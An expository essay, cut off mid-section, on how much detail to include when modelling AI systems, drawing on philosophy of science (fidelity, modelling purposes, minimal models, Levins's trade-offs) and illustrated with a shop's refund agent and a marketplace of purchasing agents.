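# How much detail to put in a model of an AI system

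## What a model of an AI system is

A model of an AI system is a simplified representation that a researcher builds to learn about the system by studying something easier. It may be an equation that predicts how fast a neural network learns, or a network of a few dozen units that stands in for one with billions. It may also be a replay of last month's customer conversations with a new chatbot in place of the old one, or a simulation in which a thousand artificial traders deal with one another. Each leaves out most of the real system. The details the modeller keeps determine what the model can show, how much it costs and whether anyone can understand the result.

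AI researchers and philosophers of science use the word "model" for different things. In machine learning, as Duede (2023) points out in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, a model is the trained function from inputs to outputs that a learning algorithm produces when it runs on a dataset. In philosophy of science, a model is a representation of some part of the world. One object can be a model in both senses. For example, a network that plays a customer in a test is a trained function that somebody is using to represent a person. Duede avoids the confusion by calling the trained function an "estimator". Here, "model" means only the modeller's representation, "network" means the trained function, and "AI system" means the network together with the instructions, tools and software around it. Established names such as "large language model" (a network trained to continue text)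 stay as they are.

A model's target is the thing it represents, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes as a selected part or aspect of the world. Two people modeling the same chatbot may select different targets, such as the training run that produced it and its refund decisions in March.

### Training, deployment and many agents

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients: the architecture (which operations, in which order), the data, the task, which takes the form of a "loss" that measures how badly the network does on the data, and the learning rule. In its simplest form the rule is

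$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $t$ counts the steps, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is the gradient (how steeply the loss rises as each weight goes up) and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If a weight stands at 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the next value is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. The computer does this for every weight at once, and then does it again, many thousands of times. Developers of language models first pretrain the network on an enormous body of text and then post-train it, for instance to follow instructions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists a further step after these two, the integration of the network into an AI system.

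*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) defines deployment as putting the network to work inside a larger decision system. A shop that deploys a network as a service agent, for example, gives it written instructions, access to the order database, a way to issue refunds, and a stream of customers whom nobody selected. The AI system's behavior depends on all of these as well as on the weights. Development also continues after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a series of often overlapping stages that includes monitoring and updates.

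A multi-agent system contains several agents that each choose their own actions, and each agent's actions change the situation of the others. Many agents of current interest are language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the actions. Suppose the shop's service agent deals with shopping agents that act for customers. The refund rate may climb because the shopping agents have found out which complaint works best, even though the service agent's weights haven't changed. A modeller who studied only the service agent would miss the cause of the increase.

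### Ways of simplifying

A modeller can simplify by abstraction, which means leaving a feature out without saying anything false about it. For example, a neural scaling law relates a network's loss to its size and the amount of its training data. It has no term for any individual weight, but this doesn't imply that the weights don't exist. A modeller can also simplify by idealization, which means deliberately assuming something false. Theorists of training often assume that layers are infinitely wide, which is never true of a real network, because this makes the mathematics simpler. They hope that networks behave more like the infinite one as they get wider. This needs checking, because the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a system at the limit sometimes behaves differently from every system approaching it.

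The two can overlap. According to the same entry, some philosophers hold that an abstraction can be false if it leaves out a factor that has a causal influence. For example, a scaling law with no term for data quality is a harmless abstraction as long as the quality stays the same, but if a developer switches to worse data, the omission works like a false assumption.

A toy model is a highly simplified model that isolates one phenomenon. The AI company Anthropic used networks of 2 to 40 neurons to study superposition, in which a neuron learns to respond to several unrelated inputs. A researcher can look at every neuron in a network that small. The Transmitter's *Not playing around*, an essay defending tiny models in neuroscience, cites this as an example of how small networks help people understand large ones. The essay concedes that some phenomena appear only at scale. For example, successive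 layers of a deep visual network seem to represent edges, then shapes, then objects.

A surrogate is a model that imitates the outputs of another model but takes much less compute to run. People usually build one to get numbers without running the original each time. In the standard procedure, which *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) sets out, the modeller runs the slow simulator at a few well-chosen settings, fits a fast function to the results and then uses the function instead. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a use of this in training, where the surrogate stands in for full training runs. A developer must decide what proportions of the training text should be web pages, code and books. Even in steps of ten per cent, three sources allow 66 mixtures, which is too many to test with a full run each. So the developer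 trains small proxy networks on some of the mixtures, fits a surrogate to their scores, searches the surrogate for the best mixture and trains the large network on that one. This works only if the surrogate is accurate for mixtures that were not tried and the results from small networks also hold for the large one. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that surrogates may lose accuracy in such cases, which lie beyond the data used to fit them.

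(Philosophers also use "surrogate" for any stand-in, including the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. In AI safety research the nearest thing to a laboratory mouse is a network that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, and it has its own name, "model organism".)

### Fidelity of parts, of mechanism and of output

Fidelity is the degree to which a model resembles its target. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) pairs the term with the "reality gap", the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and once deployed. A model resembles its target only in particular respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a wooden car in a wind tunnel, which has the real car's shape but not its material. In *Validating Idealized Models*, the philosopher Weisberg sorts these respects into attributes (a system's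 static and changing properties) and mechanisms (the causes at work in it). For AI systems it is useful to split the second group again, because a modeller can often reuse the target's own components. That gives fidelity of parts (the model has components that correspond to the target's), fidelity of mechanism (the same causes lead to the result) and fidelity of output (the result is the same).

The shop's service agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and compares it with the shop's written policy. It then approves the refund, refuses it or hands the case to a person. Over a month, it approves 60 per cent of requests, refuses 30 per cent and hands over 10 per cent (these figures are invented).

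One modeller imitates the shop's refund agent with a table that gives each answer as often as the agent did in the month's records, so the outputs match at 60, 30 and 10 per cent. When the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, the real agent approves fewer requests because it reads the new policy, but the table still approves 60 per cent. The table had fidelity of output for that month but not fidelity of mechanism.

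A second modeller copies the agent, with the same network, instructions and policy, and connects it to a test database in which every order record is complete. This model includes nearly all the parts of the real system. But if the real agent hands cases over mainly when it cannot find the order, handovers will drop from 10 per cent to almost none in the simulation, and a manager who uses the simulation to plan staffing will hire too few people.

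A third writes a program with three rules, which check whether the order exists, whether it falls within the refund period and whether the item arrived damaged. If experiments show that the real agent's decisions depend on those three facts, the program has fidelity of mechanism even though it contains no neural network. Its approvals will then fall when the policy changes. The program can't be used to study rude replies because it doesn't write replies.

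Weisberg scores how closely a model resembles its target on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rises with the features they share and falls with the features they don't. If the list of features has four attributes and four mechanisms, all weighted equally, a table that shares three attributes and no mechanisms with its target scores 3/8. If the list has only the four attributes, the same table scores 3/4. Which score is correct depends on what the modeller says the model is for.

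Matching outputs are weak evidence of a matching mechanism, even between networks trained on the same task. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to track whether a string of binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones so far. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. The researchers then looked in each network for the smallest group of units that carried the answer. They tested a group by replacing its activity with its activity on a different input, then checking whether the output changed to suit that other input. A group passed if this worked in more than 90 per cent of cases. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. These counts depend on the criterion, but accuracy tests alone could not have distinguished the networks. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, whose terms *Process-Constituted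 Intelligence* (2026) takes up, called systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function from inputs to outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also do so with the same algorithm and functional architecture.

A model's output can sound like the party it simulates without matching that party's decisions. Chen (2026) draws this distinction in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, which simulates the customers of an automated sales agent rather than the agent itself. The data were 2,790 conversations between the agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model the real conversations up to some point and asked it for the customer's next message. A second language model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). On average, the simulated messages scored 0.09 too high for customers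 who later paid and 0.40 too high for those who never did. The real non-buyers resisted in 25.1 per cent of their messages, and the simulated ones in 13.5 per cent. Telling the simulator that it was free to be bored or impatient cut the overall error five-fold, but the difference between the two groups hardly changed.

An average over all customers can hide such an error, and so can the choice of people for the comparison. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), service agents succeeded in 63.6 per cent of cases with human customers and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated ones, who supplied every detail at the start and never lost patience. Chen objects that the humans in that comparison were playing a role with an assigned goal. A person told to return an item cannot lose interest in returning it, so a simulator could match such people perfectly and still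 fail to match real customers. Chen's own evidence comes from a single service and relies on a language model as judge, though a judge from a different model family gave the same pattern.

### Why a complete copy would not answer the question

An explanation of an AI system has to be smaller than the system, even if every omission is a risk. Anyone who has a neural network's weights can make a copy that omits nothing, but the copy wouldn't tell a researcher why the original refuses certain requests. It is still useful, because researchers can experiment on it without harming the original. Simon and colleagues compare a theory of everything that happens in training to a map at the full resolution of the world, which would be as large as the world and of little use.

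An essay in The Transmitter takes the same image from a parable by Jorge Luis Borges and applies it to Centaur, a network of more than 70 billion parameters (mostly weights) that researchers built to model how people behave in simple laboratory tasks. The essay estimates that Centaur is about 1,000 times larger than a fruit fly, measured by connections between neurons, and fruit flies already show many of the behaviours that such tasks are meant to capture, such as making decisions and learning from rewards. It concludes that Centaur is a map larger than its kingdom. The comparison with flies is not quite fair, since the researchers set out to model people. But the complaint about understanding holds, because someone who cannot explain a person's behaviour gains little from a model that is just as hard to explain.

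In most sciences, researchers start without knowing the mechanisms behind what they study. Weisberg's main example is a pair of models of the old beech forests of central Europe, which grew in patches of different ages. Ecologists did not know what caused the patches, and a full cycle of growth and decay takes far too long for an experiment. They therefore simulated a forest with candidate causes, such as sunlight on newly exposed trunks or storms that fell the tallest trees, and checked whether patches appeared. Researchers who study training do not have to guess the rule by which it changes an AI system, because the developers wrote that rule. Simon and colleagues stress that every weight, activation (the output of a unit), gradient and loss value can also be recorded. They say the obstacle is complexity, because the weights affect one another, effects are not proportional to causes, and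 nobody has found a simple description of the data.

A network with 7 billion weights that trains for 100,000 steps passes through 7 × 10¹⁴ weight values, and at two bytes each the full record takes up 1.4 petabytes. A large company could store that, but no one could read it, so theorists turn to idealized cases whose equations they can solve. Duede calls such networks opaque because people don't know the high-level rules that the numbers carry out, but also grants that the numbers themselves are open to direct inspection.

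Only those who hold the weights have the advantage. An outside researcher who can only send messages to a commercial system records none of this, and even small gaps in a record can matter. In one of the four-unit networks that He and colleagues analysed, with just one unit unrecorded, a measure of how far the network works as an integrated whole was almost undetermined, however many trials they allowed. The advantage is also greater for training than for deployment. Developers have an update equation for the weights, but none for the customers who will write to the finished system or the other agents it will meet. A modeller of deployment has to estimate how those customers and agents will behave from records.

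## Deciding what the model is for

How much of those records a modeller should build into a model depends on the question the modeller wants to answer. Without a purpose, nobody can say whether a model has too much detail or too little. *Different Modelling Purposes* (Edmonds, Le Page and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of the same forest, one for estimating how much timber it will produce and one for studying its biodiversity. The two models will almost certainly contain different things, and neither is a mistake. For each element of the real system, the modeller asks whether it could matter for the model's purpose.

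In an imaginary online marketplace, 500 companies each use a language-model agent to buy paper, ink and coffee. Every week, each agent places either its usual order or, to stock up, a double order. For some months, the prices of all three goods have jumped in the same weeks. A finance officer at one of the companies wants to forecast next month's prices. An economist at a regulator wants to explain why the prices rise together. The marketplace's operator, who may admit another 5,000 agents, wants to explore what could happen if they join.

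### Seven purposes and how each fails

Edmonds and colleagues, who write about simulations of societies, distinguish seven purposes. The finance officer's is prediction, which means reliably anticipating data that the modeller doesn't yet know, accurately enough to be useful. It doesn't matter why the model works. The officer might take this month's price and add half of the latest change, so that if a box of paper went from 4.00 to 4.20 euros, the forecast is 4.30. This rule contains no agents. The only real test of it is how well it forecasts prices that nobody had seen when the officer wrote it. Edmonds and colleagues don't accept a good fit to old data that the modeller had set aside as a test, because a modeller who sees a poor fit can adjust the model and try again. They cite a 1983 check of 40 econometric models, 37 of which failed on data that arrived later, and they suspect that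 this kind of adjustment was the reason. A predictive model also fails if its users don't know when to rely on it, and the officer's rule may work well only until the new agents arrive.

The economist's purpose is explanation, which Edmonds and colleagues define as establishing a possible causal chain from a starting situation to its consequences through the simulation's mechanisms. If those mechanisms are known not to exist, the explanation is worth little. Even plausible mechanisms may fit the data only at very special settings or because of an assumption hidden in the code, and another mechanism may fit just as well. In the market, prices could rise together because agents that run on the same network react to the same news by stocking up, or because the sellers' pricing programs copy one another. Edmonds and colleagues therefore advise modellers to reproduce several patterns at once,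 usually three to five. Here the economist could add the volume of orders, which would jump in the same weeks as prices if the buyers were the cause but need not if the sellers were.

The operator's purpose is theoretical exploration, which means working out how a set of mechanisms behaves in general, without claiming that the real world contains them. Suppose that every 10 per cent of extra demand raises prices by 2 per cent, and that each of the 500 agents stocks up at random in half of all weeks. If the agents choose independently, about 250 stock up in any week, give or take 11, so total demand hardly changes and prices typically stay within half a per cent of their average. If they all make the same choice because they run on the same network and read the same news, either all 500 stock up or none do, and prices swing by 20 per cent.

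The operator can now try out the expansion. If the 5,000 newcomers also follow the common coin, the swing stays at 20 per cent. If they toss their own coins, and supply grows in step with the number of buyers, the original agents make up only an eleventh of the market and the swing shrinks to about 2 per cent. Such an exploration can go wrong if the code has a bug or the modeller tries too few settings. The operator may also mistake the result, which so far describes only the model, for a finding about the real market.

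A description records what seems important about one observed case, or a few closely related ones, and modellers tend to include a feature when in doubt. *Different Modelling Purposes* gives the example of a modeller who used long discussions with staff at a British water company to simulate how they handled crises at a pumping station. Readers misuse a description when they generalize from it to other cases.

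An illustration makes an idea clear through a single example. Edmonds and colleagues classify Thomas Schelling's model of segregation as an illustration. Schelling showed that the sharp racial segregation in Chicago could arise even if residents only wanted 30 per cent of their neighbours to be like themselves. This refuted many people's assumption that strong prejudice was necessary. It didn't show what had actually caused the segregation in Chicago, and the danger is that people read it as if it did.

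A model used as an analogy is linked to evidence even more loosely, because it is only an informal way of thinking about something else. Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which strategies for cooperating and cheating played each other repeatedly, gave people a new way to think about how cooperation evolves. But the tournaments had no defined relationship to any measurement, so we can't use them to explain or forecast a particular case.

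The last purpose is social interaction, or social learning, where people build a model together to understand one another. In northern Thailand, cattle herders and forest officials in a dispute over land worked on a simulation together, then planned a joint field experiment on pastures. This approach fails if participants lose interest or the most powerful ones dominate. Participants may also trust the model too much as a forecast.

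A model that serves one purpose must be justified again for the next, and often needs a different amount of detail. French farmers in the Cévennes used an agent-based model in role-playing sessions about pine trees spreading over their pastures, then asked to use it to draw up a real management plan. The modellers designed a new version with a finer map, because the old one was not meant for planning.

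In an appendix they call more speculative than the rest, Edmonds and colleagues give a rule of thumb about simplicity for each purpose. These rules depend largely on "free parameters", numbers that nobody can measure in the target, so the modeller sets them by hand or by fitting. A predictive model should have few of them, and few parameters overall, so that users can set it up for a new case and see how sensitive the forecast is. An explanatory model may be complex and have many parameters, as long as evidence fixes most of them. A model for theoretical exploration should be simple, because each extra parameter multiplies the settings to try. An illustration should be as simple as the idea allows.

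The three models of the market accordingly need different features:

| Feature | Forecasting next month's prices | Explaining why prices rise together | Exploring what could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past prices | Yes, the main input | Yes, the pattern to reproduce | No |
| Season and holidays | Yes, if they improve forecasts | Yes, as a possible common cause | No |
| When agents stock up | No | Yes, checked against order records | Yes, in several assumed versions |
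| Which agents share a network or news source | No | Yes | Yes, varied from none to all |
| How sellers set prices | No | Yes, as a rival cause | A simple assumed response to demand |
| Number of agents | No | Roughly | Yes, varied |
| Wording of agents' messages | No | Only if it affects orders | No |

### Adequacy for a purpose

In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher Wendy Parker develops this way of judging models into a general account. She argues that people should assess a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, which is different from how accurately it represents its target. Adequacy, she says, also depends on who uses the model, how they use it and in what circumstances. A simulation of the marketplace with an exact copy of all 500 agents may be the most accurate model anyone could build, but if it took six weeks to run, it would be useless to the finance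 officer, who needs next month's prices before the month begins.

In an earlier talk, *Let's not confirm (or falsify) our models* (2017), Parker argues that researchers should test hypotheses about a model, such as whether it is adequate for some purpose, and stop trying to confirm or refute the model itself. Nobody can check the claim that "the forecasting rule is valid", but researchers can check the claim that "the rule forecasts the price of paper a month ahead to within 5 per cent, as long as the marketplace's rules stay the same". The second claim could be true even if the rule forecasts coffee prices badly.

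Climate scientists have judged models separately for different purposes. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* reports that some models of a recent generation gave much higher estimates of future warming than decades of earlier research. The common practice of "model democracy" would have given them the same weight as the other state-of-the-art models. After further checks, scientists gave some of these models less weight, or none, when estimating warming, but not for some other variables, which they couldn't have decided from a single overall score for each model.

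Judging adequacy is often hard. Parker (2024), in a handbook chapter also called *Model Evaluation*, lists obstacles such as scarce observations of the target and models whose workings nobody can follow. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, adds that the people who produce data are often not the people who use it, and argues from a case in microbiome research that adequacy can then be a poor tool for evaluation. The marketplace would face this problem if it published a cleaned-up record of its orders. Merging each week's orders into one total would be harmless for a forecaster, but the economist would lose the evidence of which agents stocked up together. Whoever cleaned the record might not know about the economist.

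A modeller can also rescue a failed model by changing its purpose afterwards, so adequacy for a purpose is a demanding standard only if the modeller states the purpose before seeing the results. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, report a complaint of this kind by Eckhart Arnold about Axelrod-style models of cooperation. Arnold says that thirty years of simulations produced almost no successful empirical applications, and that modellers who were criticised fell back on calling their work exploratory without stating its limits.

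### Why a simpler model may explain better

The coin model of the market leaves out nearly everything about the agents. Michael Strevens argues in his book *Depth* that leaving out such details need not make an explanation poor, and that adding them need not improve it. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. To explain an event is to cite the causes that made a difference to it.
2. A modeller can test for this by starting with a causal model from which the event follows, then removing a factor or making it less specific. If the event still follows, the factor, or its exact value, made no difference.
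3. Most details of a real system fail this test when the event is a broad one.
4. An explanation that includes these details therefore contains material that explains nothing, and is better without it.

Suppose the event to explain is that the three prices jumped in the same weeks. Two facts are enough to explain it: the agents stock up together, and prices rise with demand. The model can leave out the tone of the agents' messages. It can also leave out the number of agents, since 50 or 5,000 would produce the same jumps as 500 if they all followed one coin. Even the strength of the price response can be reduced to saying that more demand means higher prices. The model has to keep the common coin, because without it the jumps disappear.

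On this view, even a false assumption can be useful in an explanation. A standard account of how the pressure of a gas depends on its volume assumes that the molecules never collide. Strevens takes this assumption as a way of telling the reader that collisions make no difference to the result.

Strevens's argument assumes that a good model shares the relevant causes with its target. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice also defend simple models in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), but they argue that the power of certain very simple models to explain doesn't come from features they share with their targets. They call these minimal models.

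Their main example is the lattice gas, a model of flowing fluids. Identical particles sit on the points of a grid. At each time step, every particle moves to a neighbouring point, and particles that meet change direction according to fixed rules that preserve the number of particles and their total momentum. Real water molecules aren't confined to a grid, and they move at many speeds. Yet when the motion of many particles in a simulated pipe is averaged, the flow is fastest in the middle and slows towards the walls along the same curve as in real fluids. Duede warns that anyone who took the grid for a detailed picture would draw false conclusions about what fluids are made of.

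Water, oil and air differ greatly in their molecules but flow in the same large-scale patterns. Batterman and Rice argue that we explain this by showing that the differences don't matter. A list of what the fluids have in common isn't enough, they argue, because it leaves open why the common features are necessary for the pattern, why the remaining differences are irrelevant, and why such different fluids share those features. Showing that the differences don't matter puts the fluids and the lattice gas in one "universality class", which *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines as a set of systems that behave similarly despite possibly drastic physical differences. The lattice gas can then stand for the whole class, so a researcher may as well study the simplest member.

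The market provides a small example of this kind. If the agents choose independently and none of them is a large part of the market, the variation in total demand, as a share of the total, shrinks with the square root of the number of agents. With 100 times as many agents, it is a tenth as large. This holds whether the agents are cautious or reckless, and whatever network each one runs on. The result explains why markets with very different buyers can all be calm, and it identifies independence as the assumption whose failure would allow large swings.

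Critics have questioned whether the minimal-model account succeeds in physics. Marc Lange argues that belonging to the same universality class is itself a similarity between model and target, so the account relies on common features after all. *Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* (2022) replies that his objections miss the point of Batterman and Rice's account, which is to explain a pattern across many systems, not the behaviour of one target. That reply gives limited help to someone studying one target, such as the economist, who has to show that this marketplace belongs to the class before applying any result about the class to it.

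The demonstration itself can also be inadequate. Batterman and Rice rely on the renormalization group, a technique from physics that repeatedly replaces small regions of a system with averages and tracks which details fade away. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) argues that this technique cannot by itself answer their three questions. The philosopher Alexander Franklin distinguishes two versions of it and thinks only one adequately explains why different materials behave alike near a critical point (where, for example, the difference between liquid and gas vanishes). So even in physics, where the mathematics is far more advanced than for any market, researchers disagree about which calculations show that a detail is irrelevant.

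Modellers of AI systems rarely have such a calculation, so a simple model may fit the data but leave out the real cause. According to Zhao and colleagues, Arnold accepts the defence that every model simplifies, but only where observers can tell the effects of the isolated causes apart from those of everything else. The coin model leaves out the sellers' pricing programs. If those programs copy one another, prices could jump even with every agent tossing its own coin, and the model would fit the prices but give the wrong reason for the jumps. The economist has to show that the sellers' programs don't matter, for instance by finding weeks in which they were switched off and prices jumped anyway.

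David Kaplan and Carl Craver, who write about explanation in neuroscience, set a stricter condition. In a passage that Zhao and colleagues quote, they require the variables in an explanatory model to correspond to parts, activities or other features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between variables to correspond to causal relations. Craver gives the example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which people can use to multiply correctly but which don't explain how people multiply, because most people don't do it that way.

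Some readers took this as a demand for as much detail as possible. Craver and Kaplan reject that reading in a later paper, *Are More Details Better?*, where they argue that more detail improves an explanation only if it is relevant, and that relevance depends on the contrast being explained. To explain why prices jumped together instead of staying flat, the economist needs only the common coin and a rough price response. Explaining why they jumped by 20 per cent and not 10 also requires the strength of the price response and the size of the extra orders. Strevens could agree with nearly all of this. The remaining disagreement with Batterman and Rice is over whether a model must share its target's causes to explain it. For a question about a particular market, Craver and Kaplan have the better case, because a regulator may act on a cause the economist identifies, and that cause has to exist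 in the market.

### The mechanism plausibility scale

Zhao and colleagues turn these ideas into a checklist for simulations, especially language-model simulations of society. They describe a model by four components: the simulation, the target phenomenon, the modeller's intent and the evidence. Each level of their scale adds one component, and the market can illustrate each level.

Level 0 is only a simulation. The operator puts 500 agents in a test marketplace and watches what they do, without looking for a particular outcome. The paper's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules.

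Level 1 adds a target phenomenon, defined so that anyone can check whether it occurred. The operator might define a joint jump as a week in which all three prices rise by at least 10 per cent. A simulation that produces such weeks is at level 1 even if it does so because the operator told every agent to stock up in week three. The simulation shows that the pattern can occur and may even forecast it, but it doesn't identify which part causes it.

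At level 2 the modeller adds a hypothesis and says which parts of the simulation stand for which parts of the world. In the coin model, the common coin stands for a shared network that reads the same news. It now makes sense to give the simulated agents different news and see whether the jumps stop, because the modeller has named a cause that could be wrong. Schelling's model is at this level when read as an account of how segregation could arise. This reading is consistent with Edmonds and colleagues' view that the model doesn't show what happened in Chicago.

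Level 3 adds evidence. The economist might find in the order records that agents on the same network do stock up in the same weeks. The paper's example is a simulation of a valley in the American Southwest between the years 800 and 1350. Its modellers based harvests on tree rings and soil studies, and household needs on anthropology. Evidence can always get better, so level 3 is a gradient towards a level Ω, where nobody could doubt that the simulation contains the real mechanisms. No model can reach level Ω, partly because a failed test never shows for certain which component was at fault.

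A higher level isn't better for every purpose. The finance officer's forecasting rule can stay at level 1 as long as its forecasts keep coming true. The scale also has weaknesses as a measure. Any relevant evidence is enough to enter level 3, and the authors say the criteria there need refining. Two reviewers who applied an early version to 15 papers agreed only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.207, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they rated individual agents and whole simulations separately, the scores were 0.503 for agents and 0.255 for simulations. The checklist is therefore more useful for making a modeller's claims explicit than for ranking published work.

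Its main warning concerns how researchers validate language-model simulations. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg, in which 22 of 35 such studies relied mainly on "believability", meaning that people or language models judged whether the agents' behaviour seemed realistic. Such judgements can support a claim at level 1. Some studies then used simulations validated this way to test interventions, which requires knowing what causes what.

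Several papers also treated evidence about single agents as evidence about the whole population. One tested whether an agent could write posts with the emotions and attitudes of a real user, and took this as support for its simulation of how opinions spread through a network. The coin model shows that this inference can fail badly. Each agent stocks up in half of all weeks, whether the agents toss their own coins or follow a common one. A judge who reads one agent's orders would therefore find them equally believable in a calm market and in one where prices swing by 20 per cent.

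## What each added feature costs

Even after settling on a purpose, a modeller has reasons not to include every feature that could matter. Somebody has to measure each feature, a computer has to process it, and a person has to understand how it affects the result. A feature with a real effect can even make the forecasts worse if the modeller estimates that effect from noisy data.

### The case against the complete model

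The biologist Richard Levins made the classic argument against complete models in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). At the time, geneticists mostly ignored age and crowding, and ecologists ignored evolution. But evidence was growing that populations change and evolve on similar timescales, so biologists had to treat age, crowding, genetics and evolution together. The "brute force" approach would be a one-to-one copy of the whole system, with perhaps 100 simultaneous differential equations and hundreds of measured parameters.

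Levins had three objections to modeling every detail. There would be too many parameters to measure, and many would each take a lifetime. The equations couldn't be solved on paper and were too much for even good computers of the time. Even if someone solved them, the answer would be a complicated expression of parameters multiplied, added and divided that would mean nothing to anyone.

The first objection hardly applies to someone who studies training and has the weights, because a computer can record everything, but it does apply to the online marketplace with its 500 purchasing agents. If each agent can influence every other, there are 249,500 influences to measure, and measuring them at one hour each would take 28 years.

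Computers have become much faster since 1966, but the number of cases to compute also grows quickly as features are added. If each feature in a simulation can be on or off, adding one doubles the number of possible settings, so a computer twice as fast can handle only one more feature in the same time. With 10 features there are 1,024 settings, which take 17 hours to run at a minute each. With 20 features there are over a million, which take two years.

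Added features can also make a model harder to understand, an effect that is more difficult to measure. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) reassess scientists' traditional preference for simple models. They report that decision trees with only a few questions have helped doctors decide which accident victims to treat first. But people can misunderstand even a model with few parts. In one experiment, academic economists drew faulty conclusions from a regression with a single variable. And a model of working memory with thousands of simulated neurons makes sense to researchers who think about it in terms of brain areas.

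Levins also hoped to make complex systems manageable by grouping details in this way. Geneticists, for example, summarize all the physiological effects of an organism's genes as "fitness". But many different details can produce the same summary, so nobody can work back from the summary to the details. In the coin model of the marketplace, the common coin stands for whatever makes the agents stock up together, so the model can't show whether the cause is a shared network or a shared news source.

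### Three strategies

Levins thought that modellers would like to maximize generality, realism and precision but can't maximize all three at once. He described three strategies, each of which sacrifices one.

Many fishery biologists sacrificed generality. They kept only what mattered for the short-term behaviour of the species they studied, measured it fairly accurately and made precise predictions for that one situation. The marketplace's operator would do the same if it simulated the coming month with its own 500 agents and their measured habits.

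Most physicists who moved into biology sacrificed realism. They wrote general equations with exact results, such as equations for predators and prey that respond to each other instantly. They hoped that their false assumptions would largely cancel out and that small departures from reality would cause only small errors. They expected any mismatch between the equations and nature to suggest which complication to add next. Theorists who study infinitely wide neural networks work in much the same way.

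Levins himself sacrificed precision. His models might specify only that a curve rises, not how steeply, so his predictions were comparisons, such as between tropical and temperate species. A marketplace model of this kind would specify only that prices rise with demand. It could predict that prices swing more when agents share a network than when they choose independently, but not how much more.

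### Must the three goals conflict?

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, denied that there is any necessary conflict. They call a model more general if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it takes account of more independent variables known to have an effect. One of their examples compares two equations for the growth of a population of size $N$:

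$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{dN}{dt} = rN + \alpha N^2$

In the first equation, the population grows at a constant rate $r$ per head. The second adds a term for crowding, which slows growth if $\alpha$ is negative. Since $\alpha$ can also be zero, the second equation covers every population the first does, and others. Adding a term to make a model more realistic can therefore also make it more general.

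In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) replied that he had been writing about the practice of building models, while they were analysing finished models. He had claimed that the three goals can't all reach their maximum at once, not that they can never improve together. The second claim would be absurd, because anyone can make a model worse in all three respects and then undo the damage. A poor model can improve in every respect, but the better it gets, the fewer such improvements remain, until any gain in one respect means a loss in another. He also asked why anyone would ever stop adding terms to a model if extra terms always improved everything.

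Levins also denied that zero is just another value for $\alpha$. A biologist who adds crowding to a model has to look for it, think about it and perhaps control it in experiments. Even slight crowding changes the conclusion. With $r = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0$, the population grows forever, but with $\alpha = -0.0001$ it levels off at 1,000.

Detail can even make a model less realistic. Levins gives the example of a model in which plant growth depends on "nutrients", which is vague but true. If the modeller replaces "nutrients" with zinc and magnesium, the model implies that nitrogen and phosphorus don't matter. Similarly, if a tester replaces "difficult customers" in a simulated shop with customers who swear, the test no longer covers forgetful customers, whom the vague description included.

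Odenbaugh (2002), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs and Theoretical Population Biology*, defends Levins on similar grounds. He argues that the trade-off arises because biological systems are complex and people's abilities are limited, so Orzack and Sober can't refute it by pointing to the formal properties of models. *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics* also replies to Orzack and Sober, arguing that Levins's views hold for evolutionary genetics too. Odenbaugh's defence is convincing, but it makes the trade-off depend on circumstances, so a modeller with better instruments or a faster computer faces a milder version of it.

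The philosophers John Matthewson and Michael Weisberg clarified the dispute by distinguishing three kinds of trade-off. In a strict trade-off, any gain in one quality causes a loss in the other. In an increase trade-off, the two can't increase at the same time. In a Levins trade-off, they can't both be at their maximum.

The price response in the marketplace shows how the first two differ. Suppose that in a model, 10 per cent more demand raises prices by between 1 and 3 per cent. Narrowing this range to between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent makes the model more precise. The model may then stop applying to some markets, and it can't start applying to new ones, so narrowing a range never increases precision and generality together. But if no real market lies in the part that was cut off, the model loses no generality, so the trade-off isn't strict.

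Levins used the trade-off to argue that scientists need several models of the same system. In *The “Structure” of the “Strategy”*, Goldsby points out that Levins reached this conclusion in two separate ways, and argues that a trade-off between generality and precision can't support one of them. The marketplace needs several models in any case, because the finance officer, the economist and the operator ask different questions.

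### The cost in estimation error

Orzack and Sober's extra coefficient adds error only when a modeller has to estimate its value from data, rather than leave it as a symbol in an equation. In a simple case, the added error is easy to calculate.

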